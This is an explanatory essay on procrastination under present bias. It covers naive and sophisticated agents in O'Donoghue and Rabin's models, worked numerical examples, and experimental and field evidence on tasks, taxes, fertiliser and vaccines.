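Giving an agent an extra day to write can change when it writes, even if it doesn't use that day. A naive agent that can write on Friday or Sunday chooses Friday. If Saturday is also available, it waits on Friday because it expects to write on Saturday, but then puts the writing off until Sunday. A sophisticated agent that can write on Friday or Saturday chooses Saturday. If Sunday is also available, it writes on Friday because it doesn't trust itself to write on Saturday when it could wait another day.

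*Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation* (Freeman, 2021) proves that this pattern is general. Giving an agent one extra opportunity that it doesn't use can make a naive agent act later but never earlier, and a sophisticated agent act earlier but never later. An agent with consistent preferences wouldn't change when it acts, because an option it doesn't take can't affect its choice among the others. An earlier version, *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016), describes a professor who extends a deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student may start later, expecting to use the extra time well. A more sophisticated student may realise that she would end up doing the work just before an important exam, and finish sooner than she would have without the extension.

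This lets researchers detect naivety without asking people to predict their own behavior, but they must observe the same person, or similar people, facing two sets of dates that are otherwise alike. A partially naive agent can also show both patterns in different situations. Freeman notes that with four or more dates, an agent with more self-knowledge doesn't always act earlier, because its choice also depends on what it thinks its later selves will expect of their successors.

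### How long a sophisticated agent can wait without a deadline

If there is no last period, the agent has nowhere to start reasoning backwards. O'Donoghue and Rabin instead use its *tolerable delay*, the largest number of periods it would rather wait than do the task now. Take again the task that costs 100 and yields 10 in every later period, with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.99. Doing it now is worth 692. Doing it after d periods is worth 0.8 × 0.99^d × 890, which gives:

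| Delay | Value today | Compared with acting now (692) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 704.9 | Better |
| 2 periods | 697.8 | Better |
| 3 periods | 690.9 | Worse |

The tolerable delay is therefore two periods. A sophisticated agent waits if it expects to act within the next two periods, and acts now if it expects a longer delay. Its behaviour must match its own predictions, and the only definite plans that meet this condition repeat every three periods.

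If the agent expects to act in periods 1, 4, 7 and so on, as long as the task is still undone, it acts in period 1, because waiting until period 4 would be worse. If it expects to act in periods 2, 5, 8 and so on, it waits in period 1, because the delay is only one period, and acts in period 2. The remaining possibility is periods 3, 6, 9 and so on, in which case it acts in period 3. So the agent does the task by period 3 at the latest.

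Without a deadline, the model doesn't determine which of the first three periods the agent will act in. With a deadline, however distant, it does. If there are ten periods, counting back in threes from the tenth gives 7, 4 and 1, so the agent acts at once. With eleven periods it acts in period 2, and with twelve in period 3. It is hard to believe that anyone's choice today depends on such counting when the deadline is a thousand periods away, so the more credible prediction is just that the agent acts within the first three periods.

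This agent cannot delay forever, because it would foresee the delay. If it predicted in period 1 that it would never do the task, it would be choosing between 692 for acting now and 0 for never acting, so it would act. The same is true of any worthwhile task, which by definition is one the agent would rather do now than never. Waiting until period 3 reduces this agent's long-run utility by 17.7, while the naive agent loses 890 by never acting.

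A sophisticated agent can still delay for a long time. If the task yields only 1.3 a period, it is barely worthwhile and the tolerable delay is 203 periods. If each period is a month, the agent might take 17 years to act. Even then, it would lose only about 25 in long-run utility, because it had little to gain from acting sooner.

The time between decisions also matters less for this agent than for a naive one. If it can start the task that yields 10 a month on any day, instead of once a month, its tolerable delay is 84 days, so it still acts within about twelve weeks. A naive agent that decided daily would put the same task off forever.

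### How much self-knowledge is enough

A partially naive agent usually expects its later selves to tolerate a shorter delay than it does itself, because it thinks they will be less biased. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that it delays for ever if the difference is at least one period.

In the example, an agent with a β of 0.8 tolerates a delay of two periods. It expects its later selves to do the same if β̂ is below about 0.85, because β̂ × 0.9801 × 890 is then greater than β̂ × 990 − 100.

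| Belief β̂ | Delay it expects its later selves to tolerate | Longest delay it expects if it declines now | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 2 periods | 3 periods | Acts in period 1, 2 or 3 |
| 0.85 to 0.92 | 1 period | 2 periods | Never acts |
| 0.92 to 1 | None | 1 period | Never acts |

An agent with a β̂ of 0.9 knows it is biased and expects to let one period pass now and then. But it also expects to do the task within two periods of any refusal, a delay it can tolerate, so it declines. It makes the same calculation every time and never acts. An agent with the same preferences but a β̂ of 0.84, a slightly more accurate view of itself, does the task by period 3. It loses at most 17.7, compared with 890 for the first agent.

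O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that an agent will do any given worthwhile task if it predicts its own bias accurately enough. They also prove that if the agent is even slightly naive about its bias, there is some task it will put off forever. Both results can hold because the accuracy required varies from task to task.

If the task yields 26 a period instead of 10, for example, an agent with a β of 0.8 slightly prefers doing it next period to doing it now. Believing its β is 0.802 is enough to make the agent expect to act at its next opportunity, so it waits every period and never acts.

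The threshold of 0.85 also depends on the agent deciding once a month. If the agent can start the task that yields 10 a month on any day, an agent with a β̂ of 0.81 expects its later selves to tolerate a delay of 79 days, but it can tolerate 84 itself, so it never acts. When periods are shorter, a smaller error can shorten the expected delay by a whole period. The model therefore gives no general figure for how much self-knowledge people need, and someone who can act on any day needs more of it than someone who can act only once a month.

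Overestimating one's bias is much safer than underestimating it. Kleinberg and colleagues find that in a project the agent must finish, a pessimist, whose β̂ is below its true β, incurs at most 1/β̂ times the lowest possible cost. An optimist that is even slightly wrong can, in the worst case, do as badly as a fully naive agent.

### Asheim's criticism

These thresholds assume that the agent always has a definite plan, such as acting in periods 2, 5 and 8. Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, finds such plans unconvincing. He argues that if nothing changes between periods, it is more natural to suppose that the agent has the same chance of acting in each one. He suggests reading this chance as the agent's uncertainty about what it will do, so the agent need not actually choose at random.

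In the c = 100 example, a sophisticated agent has about a 35 per cent chance of acting in each period. If it will act with this probability in every future period, waiting is worth 692, the same as acting now, so the agent has no reason to depart from the pattern. A long delay is unlikely, because the chance that the task is still undone after ten periods is just over 1 per cent.

If the agent is very slightly naive, with a β̂ of 0.81, it expects its later selves to act with a probability of about 37 per cent instead of 35. That makes waiting slightly better than acting, so it waits in every period. Any β̂ above 0.8 has this effect, however small the error. Asheim objects to this jump from an agent with perfect self-knowledge, which usually acts within a few periods, to a very slightly naive one, which never acts.

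O'Donoghue and Rabin noticed the problem and set such mixed strategies aside, both because they thought them unrealistic and because allowing them makes the result trivial. They also pointed out that a deadline, even a very distant one, rules these strategies out.

Asheim's remedy is to change what the agent is wrong about. His partially naive agent doesn't misjudge the strength of its future bias. Instead, it believes there is some probability p that its present preferences will last into the next period, so that it will then carry out the plan it now prefers. In fact they never last. If p is 0, the agent is sophisticated, and if p is 1, it is fully naive. Applied to the same task, his formula gives:

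| Belief p that present preferences will last | Chance of acting in each period |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.35 or more | 0 |

In this model, a little naivety causes a little more delay, and endless delay appears only once p reaches about 0.35. The jump to endless delay at the slightest error therefore depends on how O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the error. The prediction that a seriously naive agent never acts holds in both models, so it is safer to apply to real people.

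### When foresight makes delay worse

The guarantee that a sophisticated agent acts no later than a naive one applies to a task done once, in a single step. O'Donoghue and Rabin report that it fails when the agent must do a task several times. To illustrate this with the film costs, suppose only the last three Saturdays remain, with costs of 5, 8 and 13, and an agent with a β of one half must write two reports, at most one an evening.

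An unbiased agent writes on the first two Saturdays, at a total cost of 13. The naive agent plans to do the same, because that feels like a cost of 5 + 4 = 9, while waiting would mean writing on both later Saturdays, which feels like 10.5. It writes the first report on the first Saturday but then puts off the second until the last Saturday, so its total cost is 18.

The sophisticated agent foresees that if it wrote one report tonight, it would put off the second. Writing tonight therefore feels like 5 + 6.5 = 11.5, which is worse than the 10.5 for watching the film. The agent watches the film and has to write on both remaining Saturdays, at a total cost of 21, so it starts later than the naive agent and ends up worse off.

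Foresight can also stop an agent from starting a project that has several stages. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a sophisticated agent may complete a project for one reward but refuse the same project for a larger one. In an invented example, β is one half and the first stage costs 6 today. The agent can do the second stage tomorrow at a cost of 6 or the day after at a cost of 10. It gets the reward only if it finishes both stages.

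- *With a reward of 19*, the agent would give up on the third day, because a cost of 10 outweighs a felt reward of 9.5. It knows this on the second day, so it finishes then. Starting today is worth −6 + ½ × (19 − 6) = 0.5, and it starts.
- *With a reward of 21*, the agent would finish on the third day, since 10.5 is more than 10. On the second day it would therefore put the work off, because waiting feels worth 5.5 and finishing that day 4.5. Starting today is now worth −6 + ½ × (21 − 10) = −0.5, and it refuses.

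A naive agent offered a reward of 21 would start today, put off the second stage and finish on the third day, with a net gain of 5, while the sophisticated agent gets nothing. The larger reward guarantees that the agent would eventually finish, which removes the threat of failure that would have made it finish on time.

O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest, as a rule of thumb, that foreseeing future lapses helps when it makes a lapse today seem worse and hurts when it makes one seem less bad. They believe foresight helps in most real situations but have no general proof.

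### Learning from broken plans

A naive agent breaks the same plan in every period without changing its view of itself. One objection is that real people would notice. This objection is slightly weaker against Asheim's version of naivety, because his agent thought its preferences would probably change and can treat each failure as bad luck. But an agent that gives its preferences a 35 per cent chance of lasting should expect thirty failures in a row only about twice in a million tries. Asheim avoids this problem by assuming that the agent is certain of this probability, p, and so has no reason to revise it. He concedes that such certainty is extreme but doesn't think it irrational.

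O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that people learn quickly, but their model allows for some learning. It requires only that a person who has come to recognise a general weakness still underestimates it on each particular occasion.

Learning must also go far enough to change what the agent does. In the monthly example, a fully naive agent whose β̂ falls from 1 to 0.9 as it learns no longer expects to act in the next period, but it still never acts. The delay ends only when β̂ falls below about 0.85. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks that give the agent many chances to fail and leave a wide margin for error, and weaker where a tiny error is enough to cause endless delay.

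Later models describe when people would learn about their own self-control. In Ali's (2011) model, people fully learn how much self-control they have if they can adopt a flexible commitment device and their beliefs update automatically. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, drop the automatic updating. Their agent must choose to reflect on its past behaviour, and reflecting takes a whole period in which it can't work on the task. An agent that reflects learns the full truth, but a biased agent may put off reflecting, just as it puts off other things.

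In the main example, the task costs 1 and brings a benefit of slightly more than 1.5 one period later. The agent must reflect before it can do the task, but reflecting is free. The agent discounts hyperbolically, giving weights of 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 to the present and the next three periods. Today, it values reflecting now and doing the task tomorrow at about 0.083, and it values reflecting tomorrow and doing the task the day after at about 0.1.

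If an agent thinks the chance that it will be free of bias in future is above 6/7, it prefers to reflect tomorrow. If the task has a deadline, the agent puts off reflecting until the last moment that still leaves time for the task. If there is no deadline, a sufficiently naive agent never reflects and never does the task.

With the β-δ formula, the agent puts off reflection only if it is unpleasant or laborious, because the agent always prefers doing a worthwhile task next period to doing it the period after. In the c = 100 example, if reflection had to come before the task, even an agent certain that it would be free of bias would put reflection off only if the burden of reflecting exceeded about 34, a third of the effort of the task. Admitting a weakness may be that painful for some people, but that seems a lot for a chore like posting a parcel.

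Christensen and Murooka show that an agent can fail to learn about its own bias even if it decides rationally whether to reflect. Their result assumes that the agent learns from its broken plans only if it sets aside time to think about them, and that it can't infer a lasting bias from the impatience it feels today. Someone who notices a pattern of delay without trying to would learn about the bias anyway.

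## Waiting to do something better: several options and long projects

Someone who puts off a chore often hasn't decided which version of it to do. An author revising a paper for a journal can make the smallest changes the editor will accept, or rework the whole argument. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin give their agent a menu of such tasks. In each period the agent can do one task or nothing, and after completing one task it can't do another.

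The agent chooses which task to do by comparing the tasks' total benefits, net of cost. But it chooses when to do that task by comparing the cost with the benefit it would lose by waiting one period, just as it does when there is only one task. It may therefore pick a demanding task with large lasting benefits and never do it, while passing over an easier task that it would have done at once if nothing better had been available.

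In the numerical example, the agent is fully naive and has a β of 0.6. One task costs nothing and yields 11 in every later period, while the other costs 40 and yields 20. The table gives the value of each option to the agent today, first with these benefits and then with both doubled or quadrupled.

| δ | Benefits per period | Free task now | Costly task now | What it expects to do if it waits one period | What happens |
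|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 and 20 | 26.4 | 8 | Free task, worth 21.1 | Does the free task at once |
| 0.9 | 11 and 20 | 59.4 | 68 | Costly task, worth 75.6 | Never does anything |
| 0.8 | 22 and 40 | 52.8 | 56 | Costly task, worth 57.6 | Never does anything |
| 0.8 | 44 and 80 | 105.6 | 152 | Costly task, worth 134.4 | Does the costly task at once |

When δ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the future counts for more, and an extra 9 a period now justifies a cost of 40. So the agent wants to do the costly task, but prefers to do it next period. It has the same preference every period, so it never does either task and gets nothing. The costly task would have given it a long-run utility of 140, and the free task would have given it 99 with no effort.

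If the free task were the only one, the agent would do it immediately, because waiting would save it nothing. When both tasks are available, it does nothing because it plans to do the costly one. An extra task that a naive agent never does can therefore stop it from acting, much as Freeman found that an extra date it never uses can delay it.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any agent that is even slightly naive, and any menu of tasks, there is some task that would stop the agent from doing anything if it were added to the menu. Extra options can't do this to a sophisticated agent. With the doubled benefits, for instance, a sophisticated agent does the costly task by the second period, but a partially naive agent with a true β of 0.6 and a β̂ above 0.625 never does anything.

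O'Donoghue and Rabin open the paper with Voltaire's line that the better is the enemy of the good, though they acknowledge in a footnote that he meant something closer to "if it ain't broke, don't fix it".

### When higher stakes make delay worse

The agent loses more by delaying any given task when the stakes are higher, whether there is one task or several to choose from. But with several, higher stakes also make the agent more ambitious, and more ambitious tasks usually require a greater sacrifice. Either effect can be larger, so higher stakes can reduce or increase procrastination.

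Suppose δ stays at 0.8 and we multiply both benefits in the example by the same number. If the multiplier is no more than 1.6, the agent does the free task immediately. Between 1.6 and about 2.17 it does nothing, and above 2.17 it does the costly task immediately. So higher stakes do harm only within a fairly narrow range.

In the lower part of that range, up to about 1.85, the agent would choose the free task if it had to act today. It waits because it expects to have no present bias next period and to do the costly task then. A naive agent can therefore plan to do a task later that it wouldn't do now.

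With the original benefits, the agent never does anything once δ is above 0.85, however patient it becomes. Even when δ is almost 1, a naive agent with a β of 0.6 does a task only if one period's benefit is more than two-thirds of the cost. The costly task's benefit per period is only half its cost. If that benefit were 30 instead of 20, a sufficiently patient agent would do the task.

In this example, no task offers a larger benefit than the costly one. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a task the "maximal productive task", the one that yields the largest available benefit at the lowest cost. Every finite menu of tasks has one. As the stakes rise, the agent eventually settles on this task and then faces the same problem as if it were the only one. From then on, higher benefits make the agent more likely to act, and large enough benefits always lead it to act. Patience does so only if the task's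 benefit per period is large enough relative to its cost.

On some menus there is always a larger task that would do more good, though each extra unit of effort adds less. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that an agent with any degree of naivety then does nothing if it is patient enough. For example, suppose an effort of c yields the square root of c in every later period, and a naive agent has a β of 0.8. With a δ of 0.9, it plans an effort of about 20, which would yield 4.5 a period. With a δ of 0.99, it plans an effort of about 2,450, which would yield 49.5 a period. The second plan takes 121 times the effort of the first but yields only 11 times the benefit, so delaying it by a period loses much less relative to the effort postponed. With either δ, the agent puts off its plan for ever, whereas with a δ of 0.7 it would do a small task at once.

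Multiplying the benefits on this menu doesn't get the agent to act. If they double, the agent plans four times the effort for four times the benefit. On a menu where the benefits level off towards a ceiling, a large enough increase does get the agent to act. O'Donoghue and Rabin looked for a useful general rule about when multiplying the benefits helps, but didn't find one.

They did find one change that always works if it is large enough: adding the same amount to the benefit of every task. The agent then loses more by delaying, but doesn't become more ambitious. In the example with a δ of 0.9, adding 15 a period to both tasks is enough to make the agent do the costly one at once.

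### The search for a slightly better account

O'Donoghue and Rabin apply the argument to someone with $10,000 set aside for retirement in 30 years. The money earns 1 per cent in a current account. She knows of an account that pays 6 per cent and is easy to open, and could probably find one that pays 6.2 per cent if she searched.

Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $13,500 at 1 per cent, $57,400 at 6 per cent and $60,800 at 6.2 per cent. The easy switch to 6 per cent would bring the saver 93 per cent of the possible gain. But because retirement matters a great deal, she plans to search for the higher rate instead. A week's delay loses her only about $10 in interest, and searching is tedious, so she keeps putting it off while her money earns 1 per cent.

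If she had only $1,000, the search would add about $330 over the 30 years instead of $3,300. She might decide searching wasn't worth the trouble and open the 6 per cent account that day. So she could procrastinate with the larger sum but not the smaller one.

Some data on American workplace pensions fit this story. Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2003), in *How Much Choice is Too Much?*, studied nearly 800,000 employees in 647 plans. Participation was about two percentage points lower for every ten extra funds a plan offered, after adjusting for differences such as pay, age and the employer's contribution.

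This is weak evidence for the menu effect, though. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues attribute the result to "choice overload", in which a long list of options puts people off. They cite an earlier experiment in a grocery store, where 30 per cent of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent at a display of 24. The other shoppers probably weren't delaying the purchase so that they could research jam first. If long lists deter people from buying jam, they may deter people from joining pension plans for the same reason. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, the number of options doesn't matter in itself, and a single option that is better but takes more work is enough to cause delay.

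### Projects that the agent starts but doesn't finish

An agent can also start a long project and stop before finishing it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, model a project with two stages that the agent must do in different periods. Each stage has an immediate cost, and only after both are complete does the agent receive a benefit of v in every later period.

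A naive agent with a δ very close to 1 applies the same test to each stage as to a single task, so it does a stage only if the cost is less than βv/(1 − β). If β is 0.8 and v is 10, the limit is 40. The table shows what the agent does with three projects that each cost 60 in total.

| Cost of first stage | Cost of second stage | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Finishes |
| 50 | 10 | Never starts |
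| 10 | 50 | Starts, but never finishes |

An equally patient agent without present bias would finish all three. Whether the naive agent finishes depends on the hardest stage, so it does best when the stages take equal effort. If they differ, it is better off with the harder stage first, because then it wastes no effort. With the easier stage first, it puts in 10 units of effort and gets nothing in return.

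O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that wasted effort has no upper limit. In the most extreme of their examples, a project takes 8 units of effort a day for a thousand days, then 16 units on one final day. A naive agent might work for the thousand days and never do the last day's work.

People also abandon projects for a different reason. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of a project whose first step costs 1, whose second costs 4 and whose reward is 7. To an agent with a β of one half, the whole project feels at first like a cost of 3 for a reward of 3.5, so it starts. At the second step, it faces a cost of 4 for the same felt reward of 3.5, so it gives up. This agent has decided that finishing isn't worth it, whereas the agent in the table still thinks it is and plans to finish next period.

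A sophisticated agent makes neither mistake. It doesn't start a project if it foresees that it won't finish. A partially naive agent can do worse than both a sophisticated agent and a fully naive one. It may foresee enough of its own procrastination to finish the first stage, which a fully naive agent would have put off forever, but not enough to finish the second.

People can often choose how to divide up a project, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a naive agent tends to choose badly. Suppose a project takes 12 hours, with a limit of eight hours a day. To an agent with a β of 0.8, doing six hours today and six tomorrow feels like 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10.8 hours. Doing four today and eight tomorrow feels like 10.4, so the agent chooses that schedule. If finishing the project is worth 1.75 hours of effort for every day afterwards, the agent will do at most just under seven hours in one day. It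 would have finished on the even schedule, but on the one it chose, it works for four hours and then puts off the eight-hour day for ever.

More freedom over the schedule therefore makes a naive agent more likely to start a project and less likely to finish it. This assumes that an hour of work is equally productive whenever the agent does it. If people get less done in the later hours of a long day, they have a reason to divide the work more evenly, and the effect of letting them choose the schedule is ambiguous. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a firm might do better to impose almost any schedule than to let each employee choose.

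Even a very slight bias can lead people to waste a lot of work. In another of their examples, a doctoral student needs 20 units of effort to try out an idea and 95 to turn it into a dissertation. She learns how good an idea is only by trying it. A naive student with a β of 0.99 tries 15 or 16 ideas on average before settling on one, and then has only a 48 per cent chance of ever writing it up. An unbiased student tries about as many ideas and always finishes.

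A person who pauses after the first stage sometimes has to repeat it, as when a researcher forgets her preliminary results. This makes delay more costly. For the project in the table that costs 10 and then 50, the highest second-stage cost the agent would accept rises from 40 to 120, so the agent now finishes. But if the second stage cost 130, the agent would keep repeating the first stage and never do the second.

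### Precautions in a modest and an ambitious version

Many precautions, including proposals to slow AI development, have a modest version and an ambitious one. Someone with a leaking roof can cover it with a tarpaulin in half an hour or repair it properly. In the basic menu model, doing the modest task rules out the ambitious one, but a roof covered with a tarpaulin can still be repaired. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a person who can improve on a quick fix later is more likely to do something now, but less likely ever to do the job properly. Once the tarpaulin is up, another week without a repair does little harm.

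To illustrate both effects, suppose the agent can do the free task first and still do the costly one later, at the same cost of 40.

- *With a δ of 0.9 and the original benefits*, the agent does the free task at once and plans to do the costly one next period. It never does, because the costly task would now add only 9 a period. But its long-run utility is 99, and without the quick fix it would have been 0.
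- *With a δ of 0.8 and quadrupled benefits*, the agent would have done the costly task at once if it could do only one. Now it prefers to do the free task first and the costly one next period, which seems worth 155.5 instead of 152. When next period comes, the costly task would add only 36 a period, and the agent puts it off for ever. Its long-run utility is 176 instead of 280.

A modest precaution is therefore valuable if the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but harmful if the agent would have taken an ambitious one instead. Whether the agent has carried out similar plans before would be better evidence of which is true than how high the stakes are.

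In *Simplification and Saving* (2012), Beshears, Choi and colleagues studied a quick fix of this kind at two large American companies. Employees could tick a box on a card to join the company's savings plan at a contribution rate and with investments the employer had chosen. They could still choose any other combination by telephone or online. The card raised enrolment by 10 to 20 percentage points. One company posted the cards once a year, and each mailing led about a tenth of the remaining non-members to join.

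Many who joined this way kept the employer's choices for years, as the tarpaulin example would predict, even though the contribution rate was sometimes only 2 per cent of salary. But they may have been content with those choices, or may have taken them as advice. The card also made joining easier and had a two-week deadline (which neither company enforced), so the rise in enrolment doesn't show that people had been waiting to find a better option.

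Another approach is to remove the ambitious option. This works in the two-task example, and Kleinberg and Oren show more generally that removing options can help a biased agent reach a goal. But they also find that an agent sometimes follows a particular path only if options it will never use remain open. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?*, study someone who adds or deletes tasks to steer an agent through the ones that matter. If the changes make the remaining work look too demanding, the agent may abandon the whole project.

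An ambitious precaution may also begin with cheap stages, such as surveys and designs, and end with the expensive work. A naive agent is then likely to pay for the plans and never carry them out, and it will tend to choose this order if it can. If the early stages offer some protection, as the tarpaulin does, less of the effort is wasted, but the agent has even less reason to finish soon. Spreading the cost evenly gives the agent the best chance of finishing. Where that isn't possible, starting with the most expensive stage is a useful test, because a naive agent that completes it will also complete the cheaper ones.

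## What experiments and field data show about delay

The examples so far used invented numbers, usually a β of 0.8 or 0.5. Whether real people would put off the same tasks depends on their actual β and on how much of their bias they foresee. Economists have measured both, mostly by paying people to do dull work and letting them choose when to do it.

### Measuring the bias with work

For *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week experiment. Participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters or cleared lines in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, they divided a set of tasks between week 2 and week 3. In week 2, with the first batch now due that day, they divided the tasks again. Both times they chose at the same five exchange rates, under which each task done in week 2 replaced between half a task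 and one and a half tasks in week 3. They then had to carry out one of their decisions, drawn at random from either week. Everyone who finished got $100 in week 7, so the timing of their work didn't affect their pay.

A person without present bias would divide the tasks the same way both times. The 80 people in the main analysis planned an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2, but when the day came they chose 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. From these choices, Augenblick and colleagues estimate a β of 0.89 and a δ of almost exactly 1. They also recorded what people wanted when both dates were still in the future, which was missing from the April example.

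The same people also divided sums of $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, with the earliest payment made in cash on the spot. Their estimated β for money was 0.97, or 0.99 using only the three-week choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. This fits the formula, which discounts experiences, not payments. A person's β for money had almost no correlation with their β for work, so the many older experiments with money provide little evidence about chores.

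Economists still disagree about whether people show present bias when the reward is money. *How Soon Is Now?* suggests that many recent experiments missed the bias because they slightly delayed even the earliest payment. That objection doesn't apply to Augenblick and colleagues, who handed over cash on the spot. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments where people divide a budget between dates. They found present bias on average and traced most of the variation between studies to whether the reward was money. The difference between money and other rewards shrank once they corrected for researchers' tendency to report the more striking results.

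A later experiment found a somewhat stronger present bias. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 people over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, immediately or on later dates. People wanted 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives a β of 0.83. They also wanted 4 to 12 per cent fewer when they had just finished some tasks than when they were about to start. Some people seem to assume that they will feel as tired later as they do now, so present bias is not the only reason people change their minds about unpleasant work.

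The bias may be larger for real chores. In the Berkeley experiment each decision had only a small chance of counting, but a person who decides to insulate the house today will certainly have to do it. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They chose once two days in advance and again when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when a decision's consequence was certain as well as immediate. This is a single experiment, but if the result holds up, values such as 0.83 and 0.89 understate the bias in everyday decisions.

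### People who do the chore at once

Other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Freeman and Laughren (2024) gave people a task to do once, all in one day, which is closer to the theory's basic model. Their 82 participants logged in on four successive days and did one short chore each day, whatever they decided about the main task. They answered "today" or "not today" for schedules such as 16 chores on Monday or 20 on Tuesday. A random draw had already selected the schedule that counted, and those who met every requirement received 25 Canadian dollars at the end of the week.

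When there were two possible dates, people chose the earlier one 78 per cent of the time, and 52 per cent even when waiting would have meant fewer chores. They can't have been guarding against their own future delay, because anyone who waited had only one date left. The β-δ formula fits these choices only if β is above 1, which means that future work weighs more heavily on people than work they do today, so they prefer to get it over with. Of the 82 participants, 50 were consistent in every test, and 29 of those always did the work on the first day they could.

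A difference in design may explain the conflict. Augenblick and colleagues' participants had to work on both dates whatever they chose, so they could not finish early. Freeman and Laughren's participants could, and many seem to have valued that. Freeman and Laughren suggest that people may be biased towards getting tasks started, or may dislike delay itself. A one-off precaution is more like their task than like repeated work on Greek letters. But their task took less than an hour and came with a reminder every morning, so it provides little evidence about how people treat a precaution that is expensive and easy to ignore.

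### Do people foresee their own bias?

Augenblick and Rabin also asked participants to predict how much work they would choose to do on later dates, then compared these predictions with the participants' actual choices. The researchers estimated that people understood no more than 24 per cent of their own present bias.

Their willingness to bind themselves suggests a little more awareness. In week 4 of the Berkeley experiment, participants could raise the chance that their advance decisions would count from 10 to 90 per cent. When this cost nothing, 59 per cent chose it. Those who did had earlier cut their planned work by 3.6 tasks when the day came, compared with 0.9 among the rest, so the more biased people were more likely to want a restraint. But when commitment cost 25 cents, 91 per cent turned it down. They may not have been naive, since the average change of plan came to about two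 minutes of work, and few people would pay much to prevent that.

People can also mispredict their behaviour without being wrong about their preferences. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) tested whether people are too optimistic about how much free time they will have. When participants received information about their own past choices, their responses were consistent with such optimism and ruled out present bias as the only source of their inconsistency. Someone who wrongly expects a quiet week sees no reason to pay for a commitment and will finish late.

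Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, tested the prediction that naive people act later than sophisticated ones. Students had to stuff letters into envelopes on one of three Tuesdays. The job was 20 letters on the first Tuesday, 35 on the second and 60 on the third. They were paid £8, one week after the last Tuesday. Cerrone and Lades classed 49 of the 125 students in the analysis as present-biased. Of these, they classed the 31 who said they tended to delay things as sophisticated and the 18 who said they didn't as naive. The sophisticated students did the job significantly later, the opposite of the prediction.

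Cerrone and Lades suggest that habitual procrastinators know they procrastinate and keep doing it. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the study classifies people crudely. It measured present bias through choices about money, but at Berkeley, bias over money barely correlated with bias over work. A person who denies being a procrastinator may also be right. Still, the result shows that the theory's central comparison is hard to confirm when researchers have to sort real people into its types.

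### Taxes, fertiliser and flu vaccines

The largest field study, *Procrastination in the Field* (Martinez, Meier and Sprenger, 2017), analysed 22,526 tax returns from free tax-help centres in Boston between 2005 and 2008. The filers earned about $17,000 a year on average and could expect a refund of around $1,400, so they had good reason to file early.

Martinez and colleagues first fitted a model without present bias to tax filing dates from 2005 to 2007. The best fit had a daily discount factor (δ) of 0.536, which makes a $1,400 refund two weeks away worth about 23 cents today. Even then, 82 per cent more people filed in the last seven days before the deadline than the model predicted. With a more ordinary discount rate, the model required filing to feel as bad as losing between about $1,700 and $3,000. A model with a fairly small present bias fitted the data without such extreme assumptions.

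The stimulus payments of 2008 provided a better test because they changed people's incentives to file. The government's publicity linked the payments to tax filing, and people who stood to receive one filed about two days earlier. The model without present bias predicted no response, because people as impatient as it assumed would hardly care about a later payment. The model with present bias predicted the response well. Among 1,114 filers who also took part in experiments, those who showed present bias filed later than the others, relative to what the model without present bias predicted.

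Still, these people filed their taxes 44 days before the deadline on average, and only about 9 per cent filed in the last week.

Buying fertiliser is closer to an immediate-cost task with no enforced deadline. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2011) studied farmers in western Kenya, many of whom failed to buy fertiliser that looked profitable. Offering free delivery for a short time just after the harvest raised purchases about as much as halving the price later in the season did. The theory predicts this for naive agents, who respond to a small discount if it is about to expire. But farmers also have the most money just after the harvest, so the offer may have worked partly because it reached them before they had spent it.

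Evidence on health precautions is harder to interpret. *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Milkman et al., 2011) studied a large firm that offered employees free flu vaccines at work. Among employees who received an ordinary reminder, 33.1 per cent got vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those whose reminder also prompted them to write down a date and time. Writing down an appointment doesn't make the injection less unpleasant or more useful, so some of the unvaccinated employees who got the ordinary reminder had probably meant to go but forgot or never settled on a time. Most employees didn't get vaccinated even with the prompt, and the vaccination rate doesn't show how many of them had wanted to.

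Fang and Wang (2015) estimated a model of women's decisions to have mammograms, and Bisin and Hyndman cite the study as evidence of partial naivety. But a woman may also skip a mammogram because she fears the result. Mahajan and Tarozzi (2011) combined data on purchases of insecticide-treated bednets with survey answers about time preferences and the risk of disease. Martinez and colleagues note that the survey measures had limited power to predict the present bias that their model inferred from people's choices.

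### What the date of a task can't reveal

Studies like these must separate present bias from waiting for a more convenient moment. This is difficult because, as Heidhues and Strack show, a rise in completions before a deadline fits any β. They describe two people with thirty days to pay a parking fine, for whom the nuisance of paying varies at random from day to day. One has no present bias, and the other has a β of 0.8 and knows it. If the two face slightly different patterns of nuisance, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on any day.

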